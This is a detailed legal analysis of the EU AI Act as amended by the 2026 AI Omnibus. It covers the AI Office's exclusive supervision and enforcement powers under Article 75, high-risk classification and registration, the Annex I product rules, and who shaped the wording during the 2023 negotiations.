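The Commission's exclusive powers in Articles 88 to 94 cover only models. People usually use a model through a chatbot or another AI system, whose provider has separate duties. Since August 2026, for example, the provider of a chatbot has had to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The 2024 Act left unclear whether a company that makes both the model and the chatbot has one supervisor or two, and the AI Omnibus rewrote Article 75 to settle this.

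### The overlap in the 2024 Act

National market surveillance authorities supervised AI systems under the 2024 Act. Where the same provider had developed both the system and its model, Article 75(1) let the AI Office supervise the system too. It had "all the powers of a market surveillance authority" for this purpose, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems*. The article did not take those powers away from the national authorities. Under recital 161, supervision in such cases "should" take place at EU level, but the recital was not binding.

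The AI Office and the national authorities each lacked powers they needed. Article 99 left penalties for AI systems to the member states, and Article 101 let the Commission fine only model developers, so no article clearly allowed the AI Office to fine a company over its chatbot. National authorities could impose fines but had no powers over the model. If an authority could not finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the model, Article 75(3) let it ask the AI Office for that information. The Office then had 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant, according to Springlex. This procedure did not cover most chatbots, because they are not high-risk.

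The 2024 version of Article 75(1) never applied. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus replaced it on 27 July.

### What changed, and in whose column

In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems. The proposal's explanatory memorandum listed delays in designating national authorities among the problems with the Act. The table compares the proposal with the agreement in the Council of the EU's four-column document of 8 May 2026.

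| Point | Commission proposal | Agreed text | Column the change came from | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office's competence | Exclusive | Exclusive | No change; Parliament had removed the exclusivity | AI Office |
| Model and system from two companies in one group | Not covered | Covered | Parliament and Council | AI Office |
| Exceptions | Regulated products | Also critical infrastructure, courts, and some systems of police, border authorities and financial institutions | Parliament and Council for critical infrastructure, Council for the rest | National authorities |
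| AI Office's enforcement powers | Commission defines them by implementing act | Written into the law | Council | Parliament, and the companies concerned |
| Pre-market tests | Commission "may entrust" them to notified bodies | "shall entrust" | Parliament and Council | Notified bodies |
| Help from the police with inspections | None | National authority must provide or request help | Council | AI Office |
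| National authority's request for action | None | Allowed | Council | National authorities |
| Duty to answer that request | None | Within four months | Not shown | National authorities |

A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the AI Office's powers among the parts of the proposal that survived with "only targeted alignment". That is a fair description of the exclusivity of those powers, but it understates the change to the powers themselves. The Commission had wanted to define them later, and four new articles now set them out.

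### Which systems the AI Office supervises

Article 75(1) now gives the AI Office exclusive competence over two groups of systems, the first being those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission's wording required the "same provider", so a corporation with separate subsidiaries for models and apps could have remained under national supervision. Parliament's and the Council's mandates both closed this gap, Parliament's with "the same group of undertakings" and the Council's with "the same undertaking". The negotiators took the Council's phrase. In EU competition law an undertaking can include several companies under common control, so the practical difference between the two phrases is probably small.

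The second group is AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. The AI Office supervises these systems regardless of who developed the model. For example, if a small firm's translation tool is part of a very large platform, the AI Office supervises the firm for that tool.

The Council added that the AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same undertaking as the provider. As a result, if a platform uses another company's AI system, the AI Office supervises the supplier, but a national authority may supervise the platform's use of the system.

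The exceptions apply only to the first group. National authorities continue to supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and safety systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity. They also continue to supervise systems used in the administration of justice. The Act lists those systems together with ones meant to influence elections, but the exception doesn't cover the election systems, so the AI Office supervises them.

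The exception for the police covers only systems "provided by" a law enforcement authority that also developed the underlying general-purpose model. If a model developer sells the police a system built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the developer and the national authority supervises the police.

The final revision may have narrowed this exception further by moving a comma. The agreed text of 8 May covers police authorities, border authorities, "and financial institutions insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)". In the law as published by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, the comma comes after "financial institutions", so the condition seems to apply to all three. Article 74(6) concerns only financial institutions, so read literally, the exception no longer covers police or border authorities. A court would probably not read it that way,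 and few police forces will train a general-purpose model, so the mistake is unlikely to matter soon.

Parliament had also wanted an explicit exception for systems of the EU's own institutions, which the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees. The negotiators moved it from the article to recital 31. This probably changed nothing, because the Supervisor's competence comes from Article 74(9), which the Omnibus did not amend.

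### From an implementing act to powers in the law

The Commission proposed that it "shall adopt an implementing act to define the enforcement powers" of the AI Office, including the power to fine. The Commission would have drafted the limits on its own powers, and Parliament would have had no veto. The plan was also legally risky, because EU legislators have to settle the essential elements of a law themselves, and powers to enter a company's premises or fine it probably count as essential.

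Parliament's mandate left this clause unchanged, although Parliament had the most to lose from it, but the governments objected. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that the Council's second draft would give the Office less freedom than the Commission had planned. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), dated 6 March, contains the presidency's explanation of the third draft. It describes several of the new rules as based on the Digital Services Act, including those on time limits for enforcement, access to the case file and the publication of decisions.

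The negotiators then simplified the Council's articles. The Council's mandate had given the Office a list of specified powers and any other power that a national authority had. Under the compromise, the Office "steps into the shoes" of a national authority, as the presidency put it in the Council of the EU's note of 17 April, and the new articles specify and limit what the Office can do in that role. Under Recital 33, the Office may not avoid those limits by relying on a related general power.

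The Office can now ask a company for information by "simple request" or by binding decision, and must tell the company which it is using. As in EU competition cases, a company may decline a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer. The Office can also enter business premises, copy data, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission for an inspection, the Office must apply for it. The judge may check whether the measures are arbitrary or excessive but not whether the inspection is necessary.

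The text agreed in the deal required the Office to inform the provider of an inspection's subject and purpose "when ordering" the inspection. In the published law, "ordering" became "conducting". Under the earlier wording, a company could have argued that it was entitled to advance notice, which would have given it time to delete files.

Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The negotiators extended this ceiling to "any applicable provision" of the Act, including those for which Article 99(4) sets no fine, such as the AI literacy duty in Article 4. A national authority can fine an employer for neglecting that duty only as far as national law provides, but a company supervised by the AI Office faces the EU ceiling.

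The Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses an inspection or ignores an order. The limit per day is 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 5% of an average day's turnover is about €2.7 million. The limit could be misread as 5% of annual turnover, which would be €1 billion a day for the same company, but the negotiators almost certainly did not intend that.

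These powers are in some ways stronger than the Commission's powers over models, which don't include entering a developer's premises or imposing daily penalties. So if a company makes both a model and a chatbot, the Commission can put more pressure on it over the chatbot than over the model. Information from an inspection may be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". The model duties are in the same regulation, so evidence found in a chatbot case could presumably support a case about the model. A developer would object if the chatbot case looked like a pretext for investigating the model.

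Companies also gained from the change, because the law now states the limits on the Office. They have a right to see most of the case file, and the Office must send them its preliminary findings before it decides. The agreed text leaves out the explicit protection the Council had proposed for lawyers' and journalists' confidential material, although recital 33 still requires the Office to respect fundamental rights. The Council had also wanted the Commission to publish decisions to open an investigation. The agreed text requires publication only of later decisions, on binding commitments and on breaches, so the public may not learn of an investigation while it is under way.

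The Council had kept its own implementing act, which would have set detailed procedures, including one for objections by national authorities. The negotiators also deleted that, which left a broken reference in Article 75c(8). That paragraph requires "the implementing act referred to in Article 75d(3)" to specify the rules on time limits for enforcement. In the Council's version, Article 75d(3) was the broader clause that the negotiators deleted. It now says only that the Commission "may" adopt implementing acts, and only on access to the file.

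### Who carries out pre-market tests

Some high-risk systems need an independent assessment before they go on sale. Notified bodies, mostly private firms designated by the member states, normally carry out these assessments. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission proposed to "organise and carry out" the assessments itself, with the option of using notified bodies.

The Council's and Parliament's mandates both changed "may entrust" to "shall entrust". The Council had made the change by 6 March, twelve days before Parliament's committees voted, though that does not show who thought of it first. The agreed text makes the AI Office "responsible" for the assessments but requires the Commission to hand them to notified bodies. The Commission can withdraw the work from a body that performs badly.

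Notified bodies gained guaranteed work, for which the developer pays them directly. The Commission lost the chance to build its own testing staff, who could also have helped evaluate models. The change has some merit, because under the proposal the same institution could have approved a faulty system and later had to decide whether to punish its developer for the fault. But the agreed text gives the Commission no fallback if no suitable notified body exists, so a developer may have to wait.

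The requirement for a pre-market assessment affects few systems. According to Recital 43, outside regulated products it currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition. An ordinary chatbot does not need one, and the high-risk rules for biometric systems do not apply until December 2027.

### Help from the police

The Council's mandate required a national authority to help the AI Office if someone obstructed an inspection, and to call the police where appropriate. The negotiators moved this sentence to Article 75a(4), with the other rules on inspections, and it is in the published law. The fourth column of its original row omits it, which makes it look as if they had dropped it. The row on pre-market tests can mislead in the same way, because its fourth column ends with "deleted" although the new wording is several rows higher.

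The move did not weaken the duty on national authorities. The AI Office has no officers who can force entry, so without the national authorities' help it would depend on fines to get into a building.

### How national authorities got a right to an answer

Parliament opposed giving the AI Office exclusive competence, and its mandate replaced "exclusively competent" with "have powers to supervise and enforce". For very large platforms, it added that a national authority could act if the Commission had not opened proceedings for the same breach. The presidency called this the only difference between the two sides on the AI Office's powers. On 17 April it asked the governments whether they could accept Parliament's position, warning that the fit between national and EU action would then have to be worked out. The draft attached to its note put "exclusively" in square brackets.

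That draft included a right, taken from the Council's mandate, for national authorities to ask the Office to assess a suspected breach, but the Office did not have to answer. In early May a European source told Agence Europe that the two sides were "not that far apart" on several open issues, including the Office's powers (*AI omnibus European Commission confident of agreement*). By 8 May negotiators had removed the brackets, kept exclusivity and added a new paragraph 2a to Article 75.

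Under paragraph 2a, a national authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach can send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either say that it intends to use its powers or explain why not. If it opens a case, it must keep the authority informed.

The paragraph has no counterpart in any of the three institutions' columns, and its row has no text-origin label. It looks like compensation to Parliament for accepting exclusivity, since it addresses Parliament's worry that the Office might do nothing. The timing fits this reading, but the document does not prove it. The governments also had a reason to want the paragraph, because their own authorities were losing powers.

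The negotiators also kept the Council's simpler request, in Article 75a(2). An authority needs only "reason to suspect" a breach to make this request, but it is not entitled to an answer. Paragraph 2a wrongly cites "paragraph 1a" for the duty to assist the Office, which became paragraph 1b in the final numbering. The online copy *Article 75* reproduces the error.

The change means that national authorities may no longer be told about some serious incidents in their own countries. Under the 2024 rules, quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IX*, the provider of a high-risk system reported a serious incident to the authority of the country where it occurred. For systems the AI Office supervises, the provider now reports to the Office, which informs the country where the provider or its representative is based. If an incident happens in Portugal and the provider's representative is in Ireland,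 the new paragraph says the Office must tell the Irish authority, but it does not have to tell the Portuguese one.

Parliament also tried to make sure the Office could handle the extra work. It wanted the law to require enough permanent staff with technical expertise and to have the AI Board assess what the Office needed. The agreed article provides only for "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budget procedure. The sentence about permanent staff went into recital 29, and the Board's assessment was dropped.

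### A chatbot that claims to be human

Suppose a company with an EU representative in Ireland develops a model and sells a chatbot based on it throughout the EU. The Portuguese authority receives complaints that the chatbot tells users it is a person, which would probably breach the provider's duty to make clear to them that they are talking to a machine.

Under the 2024 wording, the Portuguese authority could have opened its own investigation, demanded documents, ordered the company to correct the chatbot, restricted it in Portugal and imposed a fine under Portuguese law. The company would probably have cited recital 161 and argued that the case belonged to the AI Office. The Office could have started its own investigation at the same time, and Article 75 had no rule on which should go first. The Portuguese authority would have needed the Office's cooperation to find out whether the fault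 came from the model's training, because the 30-day procedure was only for high-risk systems.

Since the amendment, the Portuguese authority cannot bring a case against the company under the AI Act. It can send a request under paragraph 2a, but it must first collect "well-founded and sufficient reasons", and it can no longer demand documents from the company on its own initiative. Collecting those reasons may not be difficult for this breach, since anyone can ask the chatbot whether it is human and save the answer. It would be much harder if the evidence were in the company's internal tests.

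If the authority sends its request on 1 February, the AI Office must reply by 1 June. If the Office takes the case, it can examine the chatbot and the model together and order a correction for the whole EU. It may ask the Portuguese authority to carry out inspections in Portugal on its behalf. Any fine goes into the EU budget.

If the Office declines, it has to give the authority its reasons, but the authority cannot then take over the case, which Parliament's approach was meant to allow. The Portuguese government could consider going to the EU courts. It would have a fairly clear argument if the Office missed the four-month deadline, but a much weaker one if the Office had replied and disagreed, because "utmost account" does not oblige the Office to act.

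The Omnibus did not extend the four-month deadline or the duty to give reasons to requests for action against model developers.

The Portuguese authority keeps its powers over other companies that use the chatbot, such as a local telephone company with it on its website. That may not help much, because the duty to reveal that the chatbot is a machine falls on its provider. If the telephone company had instead licensed the model and built its own chatbot, it would be the provider, and the Portuguese authority could investigate and fine it directly, even though customers might not notice any difference between the two chatbots. The law is also unclear about a chatbot that sends some questions to its maker's own model and others to a competitor's, since Article 75 does not specify how much of the system must use the maker's model.

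## Exemptions, registration and product lists for high-risk systems

A provider's heaviest duties depend on whether its system is high-risk. If it is, the provider must manage its risks, check the training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and meet accuracy and cybersecurity requirements. Two annexes largely determine which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, and AI with a safety role in a product covered by one of those laws can also be high-risk. Most entries in the two lists stayed in place from 2021 to 2026, but negotiators repeatedly rewrote the articles that attach duties to them.

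### "Unless" and "if"

Under the Commission's 2021 text, systems in Annex III "shall also be considered high-risk", with no exceptions. Recruitment was on that list and has stayed on it.

Suppose an employer receives 2,000 job applications and can buy one of three tools to sort them:

- a filing tool, which puts each application in the folder for the right vacancy and removes duplicates
- a checking tool, which separates applicants who say they have a required licence from those who don't
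- a ranking tool, which scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100

All three were high-risk under the 2021 proposal if their providers intended them for recruitment. Without Article Z, a general-purpose chatbot that could do the same work is not covered until someone gives it that purpose. The high-risk classification is hard to justify for the filing tool, which does roughly what a mail room does.

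The Council of the EU added a filter in its general approach of December 2022. A listed system was high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk. The presidency explained that the Act should not capture systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. A recital gave document management as an example of an accessory function, so the filing tool was exempt. The same recital said that profiling people should not "typically" count as accessory, so the ranking tool remained high-risk. The checking tool's status depended on how the recruiters used it. If they read both piles, its output might be accessory, but if they rejected the second pile unread, it clearly wasn't.

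The Commission would have had a year after the Act entered into force to specify, by implementing act, when an output was accessory. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected that companies could not plan investments while they waited for it. The federation also thought Annex III was too broad and asked for an "unequivocal way of identifying high-risk usage".

Parliament's mandate of June 2023 instead classified a listed system as high-risk if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament defined significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration, and by whom it could affect. A recital mentioned harm of low intensity to a group over a long period, so a ranking tool that put older applicants at a slight disadvantage for years could qualify.

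The provider of a tool that ranks job applicants could have argued under Parliament's text that careful testing had made harm improbable. Under the Council's text, the tool's quality hardly mattered, because even an excellent score is not accessory to the choice of whom to interview.

The choice of conjunction also affects who has to prove what. Under "high-risk unless", a provider would normally have to show that it qualified for the exemption, whereas "high-risk if" suggests that an authority would have to show the risk. In written comments from one government's delegation in 2022, published by the Council of the EU, "unless" and "if" appear next to each other in this clause, apparently because the delegation was replacing one with the other. The copy has lost its strikethrough, so it doesn't show which word the delegation preferred.

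### The four conditions of 2023

In the autumn of 2023 the negotiators replaced both tests with a list of conditions. The adopted article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems*, exempts a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions. It must be intended to:

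1. perform a narrow procedural task
2. improve the result of something a person has already done
3. detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
4. prepare for an assessment that is relevant to a listed use

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. This exception strengthened the Council's position on profiling by moving it from a recital to an article and changing "typically" to "always".

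| Text | Filing tool | Checking tool | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Council, 2022 | Exempt | Depends on how far recruiters rely on it | High-risk in nearly every case |
| Parliament, 2023 | Exempt, after notifying an authority | Arguable, after notifying an authority | Probably high-risk |
| Adopted Act, 2024 | Exempt, after registration | Arguable, after registration | High-risk |

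The filing tool is now easy to classify, since recital 53 gives detecting duplicate applications as an example of a narrow procedural task. The ranking tool is also easy to classify. Scoring someone's suitability is profiling under EU data protection law, which defines the term as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including performance at work.

The checking tool is still hard to classify. Its provider could call the check a procedural or preparatory task, and could argue that reading a licence off a form does not evaluate anyone. An employer that never opens the second pile has let the tool decide, but the conditions depend on what the provider intended. A provider can therefore improve its case by writing in the instructions that a person must read both piles, even if it suspects that few customers will.

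In September 2023, before the deal, more than a hundred civil society organisations asked the negotiators to drop the filter and return to the Commission's wording. They objected that a company would decide for itself whether the strict rules applied, and would have a financial reason to decide that they didn't.

Euractiv reported that Parliament's own lawyers were also critical in a paper dated 13 October 2023. According to Euractiv, they thought a system could meet the conditions and still be dangerous, which conflicted with the Act's aim, and they saw problems of legal certainty and equal treatment. The paper's status is unclear. In reply to an access request, reproduced in AsktheEU's *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’* (2023), Parliament wrote that the Legal Service had issued no formal opinion on the matter, but that it had found one informal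 document.

Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act* reports that the leading members of Parliament revised the text and kept most of the filter. The governments had earlier answered that the Act should not burden harmless systems. This is a convincing reason to exempt the filing tool, but it doesn't explain why the provider should decide. A more precise Annex III could have excluded filing tools without any self-assessment, and would have partly satisfied both BusinessEurope and the civil society groups.

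The adopted article partly meets the lawyers' objection, because it mentions significant risk as well as the four conditions, but it doesn't make clear how the two relate. The exemption "shall apply" where a system meets any one condition, so a provider can argue that meeting a condition is enough. An authority can reply that the first sentence still requires that the system pose no significant risk. The authority's reading suits the purpose of the Act better, since otherwise the first sentence would have very little effect.

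The Commission can change the conditions by delegated act, and the wording favours caution. It "is empowered" to add or modify a condition if there is concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems are harmless, but it "shall" delete one if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. The final text dropped the Council's implementing act, with its committee vote.

The Commission was supposed to publish classification guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it missed the deadline. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) still described them as a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July. The guidelines, which don't bind courts, discuss the filter at some length, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

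### From review to registration

Parliament's 2023 mandate would have let authorities check a provider's self-assessment. A provider that considered its listed system harmless had to send a reasoned notification to the national authority, or to the AI Office if it planned to sell in several countries. A one-page summary could be enough. The authority then had three months to object. The provider could start selling at once, but it risked a fine if it had misclassified the system and sold it before the three months ended. Each authority also had to report every year on the notifications it received and its decisions.

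Under this procedure, silence counted as acceptance, so an understaffed authority would have let most notifications through. Parliament also wanted the Commission to issue guidelines "six months prior to the entry into force of this Regulation", but the regulation could not have imposed that duty before it became law.

The trilogue replaced the review with two lighter duties, which the law firm Allen & Overy described based on the leaked text. The provider must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and show it to an authority on request. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Nobody has to examine the entry, so the safeguard depends on an authority, a competitor, a trade union or a journalist reading it and asking questions.

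In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete the registration duty and keep the documentation duty. But the documentation duty depends on registration, because an authority can ask for the checking tool's assessment only if it knows that the tool exists and that its provider has claimed an exemption. Without the database, the authority would often have to learn this from a complaint, and rejected applicants seldom know which software sorted their applications.

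A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that Parliament and the Council both restored the registration duty, "though with simplified content". The published regulation deletes two of the nine points in the relevant section of Annex VIII. Point 7 required a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was on the market or in use.

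The entry still lists the provider's contact details, the system's name, status and intended purpose, and the condition the provider relies on for the exemption. A reader of the database could see that the checking tool's provider had claimed the exemption for preparatory tasks, but not why, because the reasons are in documentation that authorities can request but the public can't. A Portuguese authority also can't tell from the entry whether anyone sells the tool in Portugal.

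Recital 22 still calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The deleted points contributed most to those two aims, and supplying them can't have taken providers much work, because they have to write down their reasons anyway and presumably know where they sell. Even so, the result is much closer to the 2024 rule than to the Commission's proposal.

### Section A and Section B

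For products, a law's position in Annex I helps determine which obligations apply, much as the filter does for Annex III systems. Before the Omnibus, Section A had twelve entries, including the laws on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices. Section B mainly covers transport, such as cars, trains, ships and aircraft.

AI in a product covered by either section of Annex I can be high-risk under Article 6(1), but the Act's requirements apply directly only in Section A. For Section B, the provisions that apply under Article 2(2) are mainly the classification rule, some provisions on testing, and the articles that amend the transport laws listed there. Those amendments require the Commission to take the Act's requirements "into account" when it adopts certain new rules under those laws.

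Once the high-risk rules apply, a maker of AI for lifts must have a risk management system under Article 9, but a maker of AI for cars will need one only if the Commission adds a similar requirement to the rules for cars. Recital 27 states that the laws in Section B will incorporate such requirements "in due course", but it sets no deadline.

In March 2026 Parliament proposed to move all of Section A into Section B and to build the Act's requirements into the product laws. The proposal responded to a reasonable complaint from manufacturers. A medical device company, for example, already has a risk management system, a quality system and an outside assessor, and didn't want to prove similar things twice. In the Council of the EU's note of 17 April, the presidency replied that there was "no support in the Council" for the move. It warned that the move would leave the sectors concerned largely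 exempt from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future" and make supervision inconsistent.

The presidency was right about the legal effect, since a duty to take requirements into account when writing future rules is much weaker than requirements that already apply. The product laws also may not cover risks specific to AI, such as the bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack listed in Recital 37. Parliament's plan might have worked if legislators had first added equivalent rules to each product law, but that would have meant revising a dozen laws before August 2026.

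The presidency offered a package of five changes instead of the move, with further concessions as options B, C and D. Most of the package is in the law.

| Offer in the April note | Published law |
|---|---|
| Power to limit duplicate requirements, by implementing act | Article 2(13), by delegated act |
| Guidelines on combining procedures | Due by 1 August 2027 |
| Narrower "safety component" | Articles 3(14), 6(1a) and 6(1b) |
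| Risk management need not cover risks that the AI does not affect | No change to Article 9 |
| Manufacturers keep their choice of conformity assessment | Article 43(3) |
| Option B: standards that bridge the Act and product laws | Article 40(2) |
| Option C: clarify which risks count, especially for machinery and radio equipment | Article 6(1c) |
| Option D: option C, plus a move of some laws to Section B | Machinery only |

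Option D did not include the change to standards in option B, but the governments ended up granting both.

### What moved with machinery

Machinery is now point 21 of Section B, and the other eleven entries stay in Section A. However, the negotiators treated machinery differently from cars and aircraft. The Commission "shall adopt" delegated acts that add AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The delegated acts must ensure that the AI Act's relevant requirements "are reflected", which is stronger than taking them into account. They must also cover quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

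The manufacturer of a robot arm with an AI system that stops the arm when a worker comes too close may therefore face much the same requirements, but the Commission will set them under a different law. If the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council blocks its draft, the manufacturer will have to meet only the requirements already in the machinery law.

The factory that uses the robot gains more. Article 26 of the Act obliges employers to assign human oversight of high-risk systems and to tell workers before using one at work. Under Article 2(2), Article 26 doesn't apply to products in Section B, and the delegated acts don't have to reflect it. The fines in Article 99 no longer apply to high-risk AI in machinery either, so penalties depend on the machinery law and national rules. General workplace safety law still protects the workers, but the Act's specific duties towards them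 have gone, and recital 42, which explains the move, doesn't mention them.

### The power to limit duplicate requirements

For the laws still in Section A, Article 2(13) instead lets the Commission limit particular requirements of the Act for particular high-risk systems. It can do so only if the product law provides equivalent or higher protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights" and the limitation does not reduce the overall level of protection under the Act. The recital on this power appears only in the agreement column of the Council of the EU's four-column document of 8 May, which is consistent with its origin in the presidency's April package.

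A manufacturer can't apply this exemption itself, unlike the Annex III filter. A medical device company that considers its existing risk management equivalent to Article 9 must still comply with Article 9 until a delegated act exempts it. Such an act can cover only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so hospitals that use the device keep their duties under Article 26, and the company must still report serious incidents.

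A product law may match the Act on safety but contain nothing on discrimination, such as a diagnostic tool working less well for patients with darker skin. Because of the "or" in the first condition, that condition by itself would let the Commission limit the requirement because of the safety rules alone. The second condition should prevent this, provided that the Commission assesses each kind of protection separately, so that more safety cannot make up for less equality.

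Under the article, the Commission "shall adopt" these acts by 2 August 2027, whereas under recital 5 it only "should be empowered" to do so. Manufacturers will prefer the article, which is binding and sets a deadline. But the Commission can't lawfully limit anything unless it finds equivalent protection, so manufacturers might get only a short list of limitations.

### What counts as a safety component

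AI that is part of a product is high-risk only if it is a "safety component" and the product also requires third-party assessment. *High risk AI system guidance published* (Open Legal Blog Archive, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats this category as deliberately narrow. The Omnibus narrowed both conditions.

The definition in Article 3 now ties a safety component's "safety function" to the purpose that the provider sets. Article 6(1a) adds that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control is not a safety component. Under Article 6(1b), a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

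AI that keeps a lift's doors open when it detects a passenger is a safety component. AI that sends lifts to busy floors to shorten the wait is one only if a fault could endanger people, for example by making a lift move while someone is stepping out. The provider's description of a system settles whether it is intended for safety, but whether a fault could endanger people depends on what the system can do. This makes Article 6(1b) the more important of the two paragraphs.

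Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) don't quite match the definition of a safety component in Article 3. The definition covers danger to "persons or property", while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. Suppose a failure of the waiting-time software could burn out an expensive motor without putting anyone at risk. The software might be a safety component under the definition alone, but Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it, and Article 6(1b) does not reverse that exclusion. Parliament tried to delete "or property" from the definition in 2023, and it has now largely achieved that result for software of this kind.

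Parliament's 2023 mandate counted third-party assessments only if they were "related to risks for health and safety". The 2024 Act omitted those words, so an assessment of radio interference could help make a product's AI high-risk. Article 6(1c) now restores the limit by excluding assessments required solely because of other risks, explicitly including radio spectrum and electromagnetic interference.

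A&O Shearman lists the new definition among provisions that were in no institution's mandate before the trilogue, yet attributes part of it to Parliament. The attribution is more reliable, because a negotiating package of 11 March from the European Parliament (2026) already contained a clarification of "safety component" in Article 6, a week before the committees voted.

The change to conformity assessment is less clear than the presidency's summary of it. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), a manufacturer of a product with high-risk AI may do so only if it also follows standards or common specifications that cover all the Act's requirements. Yet under the same paragraph, the presence of high-risk AI "does not affect the choice" of procedure. As long as the AI standards are incomplete, these two statements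 can't both be fully true, so a cautious manufacturer would use an outside assessor.

### When the rules apply

The Commission had proposed that the high-risk rules apply some months after it decided that standards and other support were ready, with final dates in case it never did. The negotiators removed that discretion and moved the fixed start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

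The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The registration duty is in Article 49, in Section 5, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns systems that a provider has exempted under Article 6(3), which does not apply to them until December 2027. The sensible reading is that providers do not have to register exempted systems before then.

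The start date also determines which systems are exempt. Under Article 111(2), a system already on the market by then is covered only once its design changes significantly. One unit on the market is enough to qualify, according to Recital 39. If the provider of the ranking tool lawfully sells a single copy on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that version to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Frequent updates would make the exemption hard to keep for long, though the Act doesn't specify how large a change must be to end it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

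## Who pushed for which wording

Governments, companies and campaigners asked for changes to most of the clauses traced so far, and many of them later received credit or blame for the result. But an actor that gets what it asked for has not necessarily caused it, because the negotiators may have had other reasons to agree. Three kinds of evidence would make the case:

1. The actor's own earlier text contains the words, or clearly requests the same change.
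2. The timing fits, so that the request reached the negotiators before the new wording appeared.
3. Participants or released documents confirm that the negotiators acted on the request.

Matching wording can mislead on its own. In *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI* (2023), which the German developer Aleph Alpha co-signed on 24 October 2023, the European AI Forum wanted developers to document any evaluations they had run "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools". The same seven words appeared five weeks later in the 28 November draft. But the Forum was responding to a presidency note that already called for evaluations, so both texts may have taken the phrase from the same source. The duties also differed, because the draft required developers to evaluate their models, while the Forum only wanted them to document any evaluations they had run.

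Deletions are harder to trace because they leave no words to compare. Researchers also have to count failed requests, or any lobby that makes enough requests will look successful.

| Claim | Own earlier text | Timing | Confirmation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany and Italy stopped the presidency's plan for foundation models | Yes, though dated a week after the walkout | Fits | Yes | Strong |
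| The Commission supplied the base text for the final rules on models | Yes | Fits | Yes | Strong |
| Parliament obtained the testing and energy duties in the top tier | Press summary only | Fits | No | Plausible |
| Mistral and Aleph Alpha influenced their governments | Yes | Fits | Partly | Plausible |
| Aleph Alpha turned Germany against a two-tier approach | No, it accepted tiers | Fits | No | Weak |
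| OpenAI obtained the exemption for minor tasks | Similar request | Fits | No | Plausible |
| Microsoft had "independent experts" removed | Yes | Fits | No | Plausible |
| Researchers' letter of 28 November 2023 restored binding duties | Yes | Too late | No | Weak |
| Spain proposed the ban on AI-made sexual images | Other governments describe it | Fits | Yes | Strong |

### The deadlock of November 2023

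After the trilogue of 24 October 2023, Parliament and the Council seemed close to agreeing on stricter duties for the most powerful models than for the rest. The Spanish presidency circulated a draft along those lines on 5 November. France objected, and a source with knowledge of the talks told the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany increasingly supported the French position (*Byte by byte*, 2023). Italy joined France and Germany.

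Kohn and van Neerven describe the governments' objections and the walkout by Parliament's staff as parts of one meeting on 9 November. There were probably two meetings, because they name a Council working party meeting, which Parliament does not attend. Parliament's staff seem to have left a separate technical meeting on Friday 10 November. According to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), they left together because the presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among them. He told the IAPP that on that Friday he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday his estimate was back to about 50%.

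The three governments set out their position in the non-paper of 18 November, and the Commission proposed its own compromise a day later. The governments wanted "model cards" to be compulsory, and Kohn and van Neerven report that the Commission's text also required developers to document their models in them. One day left little time to borrow the idea, so the Commission probably already knew of the governments' plans, or both took the term from industry practice. The Commission's text did not mention sanctions, which also suited the governments, but it kept the two tiers they opposed.

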